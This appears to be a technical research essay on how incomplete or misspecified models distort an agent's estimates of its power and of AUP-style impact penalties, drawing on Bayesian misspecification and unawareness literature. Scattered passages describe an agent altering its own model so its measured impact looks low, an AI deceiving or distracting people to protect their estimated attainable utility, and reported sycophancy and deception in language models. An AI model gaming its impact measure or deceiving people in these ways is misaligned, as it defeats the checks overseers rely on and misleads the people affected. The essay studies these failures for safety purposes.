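At the wrong door, the true probability of opening it is 0. If goals value being inside and being outside independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's average attainable utility there is 1/2, but the model's estimate is just under 2/3. The agent's empowerment over ten steps is 0 bits, but the model's estimate is more than 0.99 bits. At the right door, the same model underestimates the probability that a single try succeeds, putting it at 1/2 when the key is certain to work.

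This happens because merging the states treats a fixed fact about the world as a new coin toss at every step. An agent with only ordinary uncertainty about the door would keep the two doors separate and give each a probability of 1/2. It would put its chance of getting in at 1/2 however often it tried, since either all the tries succeed or all fail. After one failure, it would know which door it was at.

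This is also why the data-processing inequality doesn't apply here. It covers merging states at the end of the channel, after the actions have had their effect. Merging states between actions changes the channel, because it alters what the next action appears to do. Merging is harmless if the merged states have the same rewards and each action moves them to the same groups of states with the same probabilities, since no policy could then exploit the differences between them.

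Merging can also remove goals. The distribution behind POWER assigns rewards only to states in the model, so an agent that treats C to I as a single outcome has only three outcomes to value at the desk and computes an average of 3/4 instead of the real 9/10. The goal of reaching C rather than D cannot be stated in this model. A similar difficulty arises in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), which proposes that agents calculate utility from a learned model of the environment instead of directly from their observations. The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists, as specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. In an AUP penalty, an auxiliary reward that matches nothing might count as zero for every action. It would then add nothing to the penalty, even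 if the agent's action had a large effect on what the reward was supposed to protect.

### False transitions

An agent overestimates its power when its model includes a route that does not exist. If the model adds a tenth outcome, J, that the agent wrongly believes it can reach after waiting, average attainable utility after waiting rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If the model instead wrongly predicts that every action towards B leads to A, the average falls to 1/2. Explicitly forbidding an effect does not help when the model's dynamics wrongly show that effect as impossible. Klassen and colleagues note that a plan that satisfies the prohibition in the model may still cause the effect in the world.

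Errors that are as often too high as too low do not cancel out, because attainable utility is a maximum. Suppose the agent's estimate $\hat V^{\pi}$ of the value of each policy is right on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\pi}\hat V^{\pi}\Bigr]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^{\pi}\bigr]=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}.$$

An agent can press either of two buttons, each of which turns on a lamp half the time. Its estimate of that probability for each button is 0.4 or 0.6, independently and with equal probability. At least one estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.55, although the true probability is 0.5 for both buttons. The more policies the agent compares, the more chances it has to pick one that it overestimates.

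Empowerment has the same upward bias. If the estimated probabilities happen to be 0.4 for one button and 0.6 for the other, the agent calculates that it has about 0.03 bits of control over the lamp. It actually has none, and because empowerment can't be negative, any error in its empowerment estimate must be upward.

An agent can also overestimate its power because its goal concerns something that doesn't exist. In a comment on TurnTrout's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), a blog post about measuring impact, johnswentworth describes people who believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. If these people can do things that will convince them the ghosts are happy, their attainable utility is high in their own model. Johnswentworth worries that an AI told to preserve attainable utility in this sense has a reason to deceive people. TurnTrout agreed and gave the example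 of a person who is about to drive off a cliff and would realise it if they kept thinking. Realising it would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI protecting that estimate would distract them.

### Errors in the AUP penalty

With missing actions, both terms of the AUP penalty are lower bounds, but a difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on anything. Let $e_a\ge 0$ be the amount by which the model underrates attainable utility after action $a$, and $e_\varnothing\ge 0$ the amount by which it underrates attainable utility after doing nothing. For any one goal,

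$$\hat Q_R(s,a)-\hat Q_R(s,\varnothing)=\bigl[Q_R(s,a)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)\bigr]-(e_a-e_\varnothing).$$

The last bracket is positive if the model misses more after the action than after inaction, and negative if the reverse is true. Variants of the desk example show both cases. In each, the model lacks only some of the agent's own actions, and the outcomes the agent might not know about are C to I.

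| What is really the case | Outcomes after waiting (model / real) | Outcomes at the desk (model / real) | Average penalty in the model | True average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the desk gives access to C–I, and the agent doesn't know | 2 / 2 | 2 / 9 | 0 | 7/30 |
| Both places give access to C–I, and the agent knows only about the desk | 2 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 7/30 | 0 |
| Both places give access to C–I, and the agent knows about neither | 2 / 9 | 2 / 9 | 0 | 0 |
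| Only waiting leaves C–I within reach, and the agent doesn't know | 2 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 0 | 7/30 |

Suppose again that going to the desk earns a reward of 0.2 and that $\lambda$ is 1. An agent that knows about the terminal but not that waiting leaves the same outcomes open divides 7/30 by its SCALE of 2/3 and gets a penalty of 0.35. Because this exceeds the reward, it stays where it is, giving up the reward to avoid a gain in power that would not have occurred. When the agent unknowingly gives up seven outcomes by going to the desk, the true SCALE is 9/10 and the true scaled penalty is 7/27, or about 0.26. This also exceeds the reward, so the agent should stay away, but it computes a penalty of zero and goes.

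How much harm these errors do depends on their direction. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of methods for limiting an AI's effects on the world, points out that a designer has more room to overestimate the impact of actions than to underestimate it. Overestimating makes the agent somewhat less useful, whereas underestimating makes the impact penalty too small to stop some of the actions it was meant to prevent.

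Naiff and Goel also show that AUP has the same general form as relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018. Relative reachability measures how easily the agent could reach each state in the model and adds up the losses relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. For each of a set of reward functions, both methods compare the value attainable from the baseline state with the value attainable from the actual state, then take a weighted sum of the differences. AUP uses the absolute size of each difference, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Relative reachability therefore ignores the new outcomes at the desk even when the model is perfect, and an agent using it does not become overcautious if its model wrongly predicts that the desk adds outcomes. But if going to the desk cuts off seven outcomes that the model lacks, both methods miss that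 loss.

The agent may introduce defects into its model itself. Its own model supplies both the baseline and the predicted change, so Naiff and Goel warn that the agent has an incentive to alter the model until it "believes" its impact is low. In the original desk example, an agent that doesn't know about the terminal goes to the desk and scores 0.2 on the measure it maximises, while one that knows stays where it is and scores 0.

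### Experiments with incomplete models

A short literature search found no experiment that removed a feature or an action from an otherwise correct model and then measured how well AUP or relative reachability worked. Naiff and Goel called the literature on world models in low-impact methods lacking, and proposed building toy environments with imperfect models to test the methods. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes incomplete models as inevitable in complex real-world settings, whether the models are handwritten or learned. An AUP penalty calculated from such a model can miss effects on whatever the model leaves out.

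The most closely related experiments are about side effects in general. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) studied agents that start with a correct model of their task but no knowledge of its side effects. In one simulation, an agent pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid as fast as it can. Pushing the box over one kind of surface does severe damage, with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another does mild damage, with a penalty of 5. In the second simulation, a car splashes water if it drives fast through a puddle. The penalty is 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Each simulation had five layouts, and the results were averaged over 100 trials.

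The agent learned about the penalties from feedback. In the most informative form, it queried random pairs of states and actions and received the exact penalty for each. In other forms, a person approved or disapproved its actions, corrected it as it went, or demonstrated the task. The agent then trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, to estimate the penalty in situations it had not asked about, and planned again. It could give up a limited amount of task performance to avoid damage. When its state description included the relevant features, 500 random queries were enough to reduce the damage significantly.

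The researchers then removed those features. In the box simulation, the predictor no longer received the surface type, only whether the agent was pushing the box. In the driving simulation, it no longer received information about puddles and pedestrians, only the car's speed. The agents became worse at avoiding side effects in both simulations. The feedback now conflicted, since pushing the box was harmful in one place and harmless in another where the predictor's input was the same.

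This is the merged-states problem, and more feedback of the same kind would not solve it. If a fifth of the floor carries a penalty of 10 and the rest is harmless, such a predictor can do no better than to expect a penalty of 2 for pushing the box over any cell. The expected damage then depends only on how many cells the box crosses, so the agent prefers the shortest route even if it runs across the rug. A predictor with the agent's coordinates could memorise the bad cells in one room, but that would not help in another room.

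Saisubramanian and colleagues also included a version of relative reachability for comparison. It performed poorly with a model of side effects learned from random queries, however many queries the agent made. With a perfect model it did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew all the penalties from the start. This suggests that such a penalty depends heavily on the quality of the model. The result is weak evidence about the original method, though, because the researchers had to modify that method to fit a setting that breaks its assumptions, and they did not isolate the effect of a missing feature.

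People can also change the environment instead of the agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) gave the box-pushing agent a state description that included only its position and whether it was pushing the box. The room contained a rug and a vase that the agent could not represent, and damaging either carried a penalty of 5. A simulated designer watched the agent's planned routes and chose among 24 modifications, such as moving the vase to a corner or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five routes, the designer found a modification that prevented the damage without changing the agent's plan.

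Feedback did worse. When the agent learned only which observed actions a person disapproved of, it did about as much damage as with no feedback, because it replaced a disapproved action with another that could be just as bad. Training a predictor on the feedback helped somewhat in the 2021 experiments. In the 2022 version, feedback failed, partly because of the missing features and partly because the agent had no extra time for its task.

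In the desk example, the equivalent would be to unplug the terminal. The agent's model would still have two outcomes at the desk, which would now be correct, as would the modelled penalty of zero. The method depends on someone who knows what the terminal does and is willing to act. In surveys with 180 valid responses each, 74% of people said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would install a pothole sensor for a self-driving car. The questions were hypothetical and concerned minor side effects, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restricted their method to damage that is undesirable but not a safety risk. They also let the designer test a change and undo it if it did not work. This is possible with a rug, but may not be possible once an agent has used the terminal.

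## What Bayesian learning does when every hypothesis is false

In the box-pushing experiments, more feedback could not make up for a feature the predictor lacked. Statisticians and economists have worked out more generally what more data does for a Bayesian learner when none of its hypotheses is true. The learner's predictions stay nearly as good as those of its best hypothesis, but its other conclusions, including those about its own power, can stay wrong however much data it gets.

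### The bounded-loss property

The guarantee about predictions is the bound already given for low priors: a Bayesian agent's total logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what it observed) exceeds that of any hypothesis $k$ with prior weight $w_k$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits. It follows from taking logarithms of the agent's probability for a sequence of observations $e$,

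$$P(e)=\sum_h w_h\,h(e)\;\ge\;w_k\,k(e).$$

The true environment does not appear in this inequality, so the bound holds even if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts, with posterior probability as the agent's trust in each. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent trusts it more. By the time the agent's total loss exceeds expert $k$'s by $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits, the agent trusts $k$ completely and copies its predictions.

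The bound is relative only to the agent's own hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.3 or 0.7, and gives each a prior of 1/2. However long it watches, it loses at most 1 bit more than the better of the two. But over 1,000 tosses it typically loses about 1,110 bits, while a predictor that gave heads probability 0.5 would lose 1,000.

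### Beliefs that never settle

The same coin shows what happens to the agent's beliefs. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.7 is

$$\ln\frac{P(0.7\mid\text{data})}{P(0.3\mid\text{data})}=(H-T)\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.847\,(H-T).$$

Each head adds 0.847 to the log-odds and each tail subtracts 0.847. Since the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Such a walk returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any given limit in both directions.

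| Heads minus tails | Log-odds for 0.7 | Probability of the 0.7 hypothesis | Predicted probability of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.927 | 0.671 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 0.986 | 0.694 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.700 |

After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is normal, which gives odds of more than $10^{36}$ to 1 for a false hypothesis. Later tosses will eventually reverse these odds, then reverse them again. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, work through the same case with hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75 and note that the result does not depend on the prior.

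The agent is also badly calibrated, because heads comes up only half the time when the agent gives it a probability of 0.7. The agent can also seem to have settled on one hypothesis for a long time. By the arcsine law for random walks, in about 40% of long runs one of the two hypotheses is ahead for at least 90% of the tosses.

A penalty on power that is computed from such beliefs will keep changing as they do. In a variant of the desk example, the agent knows about the terminal and its seven outcomes, but the terminal works only on a random half of all days. Each evening a lamp, visible from anywhere, shows whether it worked that day. The agent's two hypotheses are that it works on 30% of days and that it works on 70%. The agent finds out at the desk whether the terminal is working, so the average AUP penalty is again 7/30 times the probability that it works. After division by the SCALE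 of 2/3, the true penalty is 0.175, while the agent's estimate wanders between 0.105 and 0.245. If $\lambda$ is 1 and going to the desk earns 0.15, the true penalty would keep the agent away every day. Using its own estimate, the agent goes whenever the terminal has failed on more days than it has worked, and such periods keep recurring forever.

### Berk's theorem

The coin is a special case because its two hypotheses fit equally well. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution $Q$ to a hypothesis $Q_\theta$,

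$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right],$$

where $q$ and $q_\theta$ are the probabilities (or densities) that the two give to an observation. The divergence is the average extra loss per observation from using the hypothesis instead of the truth, measured with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the agent's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If several are tied, the posterior may never converge within that set. Esponda and Pouzo prove a version in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the prior gives positive probability to every region of the parameter space. The posterior probability of any closed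 set of hypotheses that excludes the best-fitting ones then shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. This happens because, by the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses approaches the difference between their divergences, so the total grows in proportion to the amount of data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

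For example, suppose the agent's hypotheses about the fair coin's probability of heads are 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next closest. After 1,000 tosses, the odds for 0.6 against 0.3 are typically around $10^{29}$ to 1, so the agent's beliefs have converged and it is practically certain that the probability is 0.6, when it is actually 0.5.

If frequencies in the data never stabilize, a Bayesian agent may never reach even a good approximation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes its observations are independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. If heads and tails simply alternate, the agent's probability for heads approaches 1/2, the best prediction its model class allows. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each run giving a probability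 of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, which will not appear in the next run. The agent considers the correct side more likely only after about a third of that next run.

### What a good fit leaves open

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts observations, but an agent can predict observations well and still be wrong about other things. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, an agent's estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, its estimates of latent variables (things it infers but never observes) may be bad, and it may fail to identify causal structure.

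The agent's estimate of an average can be wrong because the logarithmic loss does not depend on what an observation is worth. Suppose a machine pays a prize on 1% of tries, and the agent considers only 0.1% and 3%. The 3% hypothesis has the smaller divergence, 0.009 against 0.014, so the agent comes to expect three times the true average payout. With a prize of 1,000, it expects 30 instead of 10, and the error grows in proportion to the prize. The agent can also be wrong about a latent variable. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and every hypothesis assumes it is accurate, the agent predicts the readings perfectly but always believes the room is 2 degrees warmer than it is.

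Causal errors affect estimates of power most directly. For example, suppose a timer switches a lamp and a fan on and off together. If the agent's hypotheses leave out the timer and treat the lamp as controlling the fan, the agent can predict the fan from the lamp without error as long as it only watches. But it also concludes that it could control the fan by switching the lamp, which would give it 1 bit of empowerment over the fan, when its true empowerment is 0.

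### When the agent's actions produce the data

Berk's theorem is about an observer. For an agent that acts, the data depend on what it does, and what it does depends on what it has learned. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this loop can come to rest. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $x$. The fit of hypothesis $\theta$ is now a weighted divergence,

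$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

in which each action counts as often as the agent takes it. A strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief that puts all its probability on hypotheses minimising $K(\sigma,\theta)$. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under their assumptions, at least one such equilibrium always exists and that if behaviour settles down, it settles on one.

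Their example of this loop is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that average sales at price $x$ are $a-bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has $a=42$ and $b=4$, which is outside the class.

| What the seller has been charging | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 |
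| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10 | Several, with $a=2+10b$ | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| Always 2 | $a=40$, $b=3$ | 68 | 100 |
| 2 in 35 cases out of 36, otherwise 10 | $a=40$, $b=10/3$ | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| True values | None in the class | 68 | 20 |

A seller who always charges 10 comes to believe that 2 is better, and one who always charges 2 comes to believe that 10 is better. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the third row, where the seller keeps trying both prices and still sees no difference between them, although the true difference in revenue is 48. Trying both prices does not correct the error because no line in the class fits both. The AUP penalty also depends on differences between the values of actions, so for this goal it would be 0 instead of 48.

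*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible end points of learning to actions that are optimal under a belief that puts all its weight on some of the best-fitting hypotheses. This restriction matters when many hypotheses fit equally well, as they do for a seller who only charges 10.

Behaviour may also never settle. A weaker concept, Berk–Nash rationalizability, covers such cases, and *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems. To find the rationalizable actions, one starts with all the actions, discards any that no belief learnable from the remaining ones would justify, and repeats until no more can be discarded. Under the theory's assumptions, the actions left include every action the agent keeps taking in the long run, even if it cycles among them forever. The procedure requires knowing the true environment as well as the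 agent's model class, so an agent cannot use it to check itself.

Xu and colleagues report that sycophancy and deception in six language models followed the patterns they had derived. They recommend designing an agent's model class so that it cannot represent beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This could backfire in an agent that has to estimate its own power, because the designer may remove a hypothesis about a route to influence.

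### Perfect prediction and misjudged power

The weighted divergence gives zero weight to actions the agent never takes. Esponda and Pouzo point out that it therefore does not restrict beliefs about those actions beyond the limits the model class already imposes. Measures of power also count policies the agent does not follow, so they depend on these beliefs.

In the original desk example, the model has no hypothesis about the terminal. If walking to the desk reduces reward by 0.05 and earns nothing, the agent waits every day. Its model is right about waiting, so the weighted divergence is 0, the best possible value, and waiting is optimal given its belief. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which every prediction the agent tests comes true, but its estimates of POWER at the desk and of the AUP penalty for going there never improve.

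The error may be harmless while the agent stays away from the desk. But if its designers later offer 0.2 for a job there, the agent will go, because it still computes a penalty of zero. A long record of accurate predictions might reassure the designers, although none of those predictions was about the desk.

The agent would also have no reason to suspect its model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that in a Berk–Nash equilibrium only the outside analyst considers that the model may be wrong, while the players simply maximise expected utility. Checking the model against the data would help the seller, who expects average sales of 6.7 at the high price and sees 2. It would also expose the two-hypothesis coin model, since neither 0.3 nor 0.7 matches a long-run frequency of one half, but the waiting agent's model would pass any such check.

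Competition between agents might not remove the error either. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies which wrong models could persist in a population by comparing the payoffs that agents actually receive. An agent that knows about the terminal but has no reason to use it waits, just like an agent that doesn't know about it, and both earn the same payoff.

If the agent does go to the desk and the terminal gives it outcome C, Bayes' rule leaves the posterior undefined (0/0), because every hypothesis gave this observation a probability of zero. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases by assumption. If the designer avoids the problem by adding a little random noise to each hypothesis, the agent can keep updating, but it treats the terminal's effects as noise.

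### Merging of opinions

A true hypothesis would remove only part of this problem. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a learner's predictions merge with the truth if every event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Write $P$ for the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations, $Q$ for the learner's, and $h_t$ for what it has seen by time $t$. Then

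$$\sup_A\bigl|P(A\mid h_t)-Q(A\mid h_t)\bigr|\to 0$$

with true probability 1, where $A$ ranges over all events, including ones about the infinite future. A grain of truth with prior weight $w$ is enough, because $Q(A)\ge w\,P(A)$ for every event.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, which includes a full proof, shows that merging can fail completely without this condition. For example, the agent with the two-hypothesis coin model is sure that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.3 or 0.7, so it gives probability 0 to the event "in the long run, half the tosses are heads", whose true probability is 1. No finite number of tosses changes either probability, so the largest disagreement stays at 1 forever. However, the condition is stricter than ordinary prediction requires. If a coin's bias is 0.65 and the agent spreads its prior smoothly over all biases, its predictions for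 the next toss converge to the truth even though it gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

For an acting agent, both distributions are over the histories that its own policy produces. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this to show that value estimates converge. If total discounted reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event under that policy. This is why an agent with a grain of truth learns the value of its own policy but can still misjudge its power.

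When the model class contains the true environment, exploration can reduce the error. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), if an agent's probability of imitating another policy at certain times stays above some fixed positive number, its predictions for that policy at those times also converge to the truth. Leike's thesis also describes agents that seek information instead of reward, choosing actions by how much they expect each one to shift their beliefs between hypotheses. These agents learn the value even of actions they end up not taking. But if no hypothesis in such an agent's class includes the terminal, the agent expects to learn nothing about the terminal at the desk.

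A measure of unfinished exploration has the same limitation. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, defines one that an agent can calculate from its own beliefs:

$$\mathrm{EP}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_t)\,\bigl|V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}-\hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}\bigr|.$$

Exploration potential compares the value of the best policy $\pi^*_\nu$ in each environment $\nu$ in the class with the agent's current estimate $\hat V$ for the same policy, and weights the gap by the posterior probability of $\nu$. Suppose the agent's goal is to reach outcome C, worth 1, and it gives the terminal hypothesis a probability of 0.01. The best policy under that hypothesis is worth 1, but the agent estimates it at 0.01. The exploration potential is then 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, which is small but shows that the agent has something left to find out. An agent without the terminal hypothesis calculates an exploration potential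 of 0, even though it estimates its attainable utility for C at 0 when the true value is 1.

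## Discovering actions the agent does not know it has

An agent whose hypotheses all leave out the terminal cannot find out about it by updating its beliefs. But an agent may know that its list of actions is incomplete without knowing what is missing, as the owner of a new phone knows the phone has features they haven't found yet. Such an agent can search for the missing actions. Whether it finds them, and what it can conclude if it doesn't, depends on how the chance of discovery changes as the search goes on.

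### Learning with a complete list of actions

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives a learning algorithm for agents that know all their actions but not what the actions do. The agent starts with a model in which every action earns the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where this continues forever. It follows the best plan in this model. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the model's optimistic entry for that action and state with the rewards and transition frequencies it has observed. At any time, its plan either earns close to the best achievable average reward or gives it a fair chance of learning something new.

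The agent has a limited number of entries to learn, so with high probability it reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a few other quantities, such as the required precision. The optimistic values can also serve as upper bounds on attainable utility. But an agent that already earns the highest possible reward has no reason to try anything else, so R-MAX may never learn the transition probabilities needed to evaluate other goals when computing POWER and the AUP penalty.

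Missing states are a fairly mild problem for such an agent, because it can try its usual actions in any new state it reaches. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that initially gives a new state the average value of the states it knows. They prove that its total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes.

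The proof assumes that every action has at least a small chance of leading to any state, and that a "homeland condition" holds: with high probability, undiscovered states are worth no more than the average known state. This condition does not suit measures of power because they cover many goals. Suppose the agent knows outcomes A and B but not C, and C is worth less than the average of A and B. Under the opposite goal, which turns each value $v$ into $1-v$, C is worth more than the average of A and B, so the condition fails.

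### The explore action

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study the harder case of missing actions. In their framework, the agent is aware of only some of the actions available in each state, but it always has an extra action, "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action, which the agent can then try. The discovery probability $D(j,t)$ is the chance that the $t$-th exploration in a state reveals a new action, given that $j$ actions remain undiscovered there and the previous $t-1$ explorations have failed.

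How $D$ changes with $t$ depends on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a phone, because each spot they rule out leaves fewer to try. It stays constant if the agent tests random candidates from a fixed list. It falls for a mathematician looking for a proof, perhaps because mathematicians try their most promising ideas first. Halpern and colleagues instead say it falls because a long failure suggests there is no proof, but $D$ is a probability that already assumes there is something to find.

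### A search that may never succeed

In their main example there is one state, and the agent knows an action that earns $r_1$ at each step. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action earns more, $r_2$, but not what the action is. The discovery probability is $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$. The chance of having found nothing after $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{k+2}{k+1}=\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{2}=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

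This is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to 1/2. So no strategy can find the better action with probability above 1/2, and the expected reward per step is at most $(r_1+r_2)/2$.

True power counts undiscovered actions, so the agent in this example knows its attainable utility is exactly $r_2$ per step, even though it may never achieve that utility. A penalty on true power would not discourage the search, because finding the action does not change true power.

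Halpern and colleagues prove a general version. If $D(1,t)$ is always below 1 and the sum $D(1,1)+D(1,2)+\dots$ is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward in every environment compatible with what the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, everything about the actions it is aware of and the highest possible reward, provided that this reward is more than it can get with those actions. (If there is only one state, the condition applies to the sum of $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.)

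The proof uses a lower bound on the probability that the agent never discovers anything. Let $D$ be the probability of discovery on a given attempt. If $D$ never exceeds some $b<1$, then $1-D\ge(1-b)^{D/b}$ for each attempt. Multiplying over all attempts gives a probability of at least $(1-b)^{\Sigma/b}$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of the discovery probabilities, and this is positive when $\Sigma$ is finite. In the example, $\Sigma$ is about 0.645 and $b$ is 1/4, so the bound is 0.476, slightly below the true limit of 1/2.

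### How long a search has to be

When the sum is infinite, the agent can succeed. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$, the chance of finding nothing in $T$ attempts is at most

$$e^{-[D(1,1)+\dots+D(1,T)]},$$

which tends to 0. Halpern and colleagues use this in URMAX, a version of R-MAX with the explore action. In each state, the agent stops exploring once the sum reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ the overall failure probability it accepts. The chance that it has then missed a discoverable action is at most $\delta/4N$ per state. It doesn't need to know $N$, the number of actions or the highest reward in advance, because it starts with guesses and keeps raising them. It eventually plays near-optimally, but it never finds out when it has reached that point.

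The agent can learn in polynomial time if and only if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, learning takes exponential time. The table shows how many fruitless attempts are needed before the chance of having missed a single hidden action falls to a given level.

| Discovery probability D(1,t) | Growth of the sum over T attempts | Attempts for a 1% chance | Attempts for a 0.1% chance |
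| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Like T | 459 | 688 |
| 1/(t+1) | Like ln T | 99 | 999 |
| 1/((t+1) ln(t+1)) | Like ln ln T | About 14 billion | More than 10¹⁰¹ |
| 1/(t+1)² | Never exceeds 0.645 | Impossible | Impossible |

Reducing the chance to a tenth of its value multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten in the second row and raises that number to roughly its tenth power in the third.

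Polynomial time can still be far too long. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, used URMAX to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. In the finer of two brute-force versions, each action was a sequence of four postures, with three possible positions for each of six leg joints, which gave $(3^6)^4$, or about 282 billion, candidates. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. With random testing, $D$ is constant and the theorem guarantees polynomial time, but finding one particular action with 99% probability would take about 1.3 trillion tests. In 24 hours the search found 89 useful actions. These were enough for the robot to walk, but they give little indication of how many useful actions the search missed.

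The robot was also only mildly unaware, because its program could list every candidate and lacked only information about which ones were useful.

### An unknown number of hidden actions

URMAX can do without the number of actions because Halpern and colleagues assume that $D(j,t)$ does not fall as $j$ grows. A search long enough to find one hidden action is then long enough when there are more. Without this assumption, a known upper limit on the number of actions can make all the difference. In another of their examples, $D(j,t)=1/(t+j)$, so the chance that $t$ attempts find nothing is

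$$\frac{j}{j+1}\cdot\frac{j+1}{j+2}\cdots\frac{j+t-1}{j+t}=\frac{j}{t+j}.$$

If the agent knows that there are at most ten actions, 990 failed attempts bring this chance to 1% or less. If it doesn't know an upper limit, no number of attempts is enough. After 1,000 failures there could still be 9,000 undiscovered actions, in which case the search had a 90% chance of finding nothing. In the example, the $i$-th action pays a reward of $i$, so the best hidden action could pay any multiple of what the agent earns now. If each of the 9,000 actions led to a distinguishable outcome, the agent's empowerment would be more than 13 bits.

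Halpern and colleagues think it would be strange for actions to become harder to find when there are more of them. But this could happen if a machine with more functions needed longer commands, giving the agent more combinations to try.

### What a fruitless search says about power

Suppose the agent at the desk thinks there is a 50% chance that one hidden action exists that would give it access to the seven outcomes C to I. Let $q$ be the chance that its search would find nothing if the action existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the action exists is $q/(1+q)$ by Bayes' rule. The expected gain in average attainable utility from going to the desk is 7/30 times this probability, which is 0.117 before any search.

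| After 99 fruitless attempts | If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1) | If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of finding nothing if the action exists | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Probability that the action exists | 0.0099 | 0.336 |
| Expected gain in average attainable utility | 0.002 | 0.078 |

In the right-hand column, the probability never falls below 1/3, however long the agent searches. An agent can therefore draw very different conclusions about its power from the same 99 failures, depending on $D$. Halpern and colleagues treat $D$ as the agent's subjective probability and give it to the algorithm as an input. An agent that wrongly assumes the $D$ in the left-hand column will be almost sure that there is nothing left to find. This is another case of misspecification, and the agent could not detect it from the failures alone.

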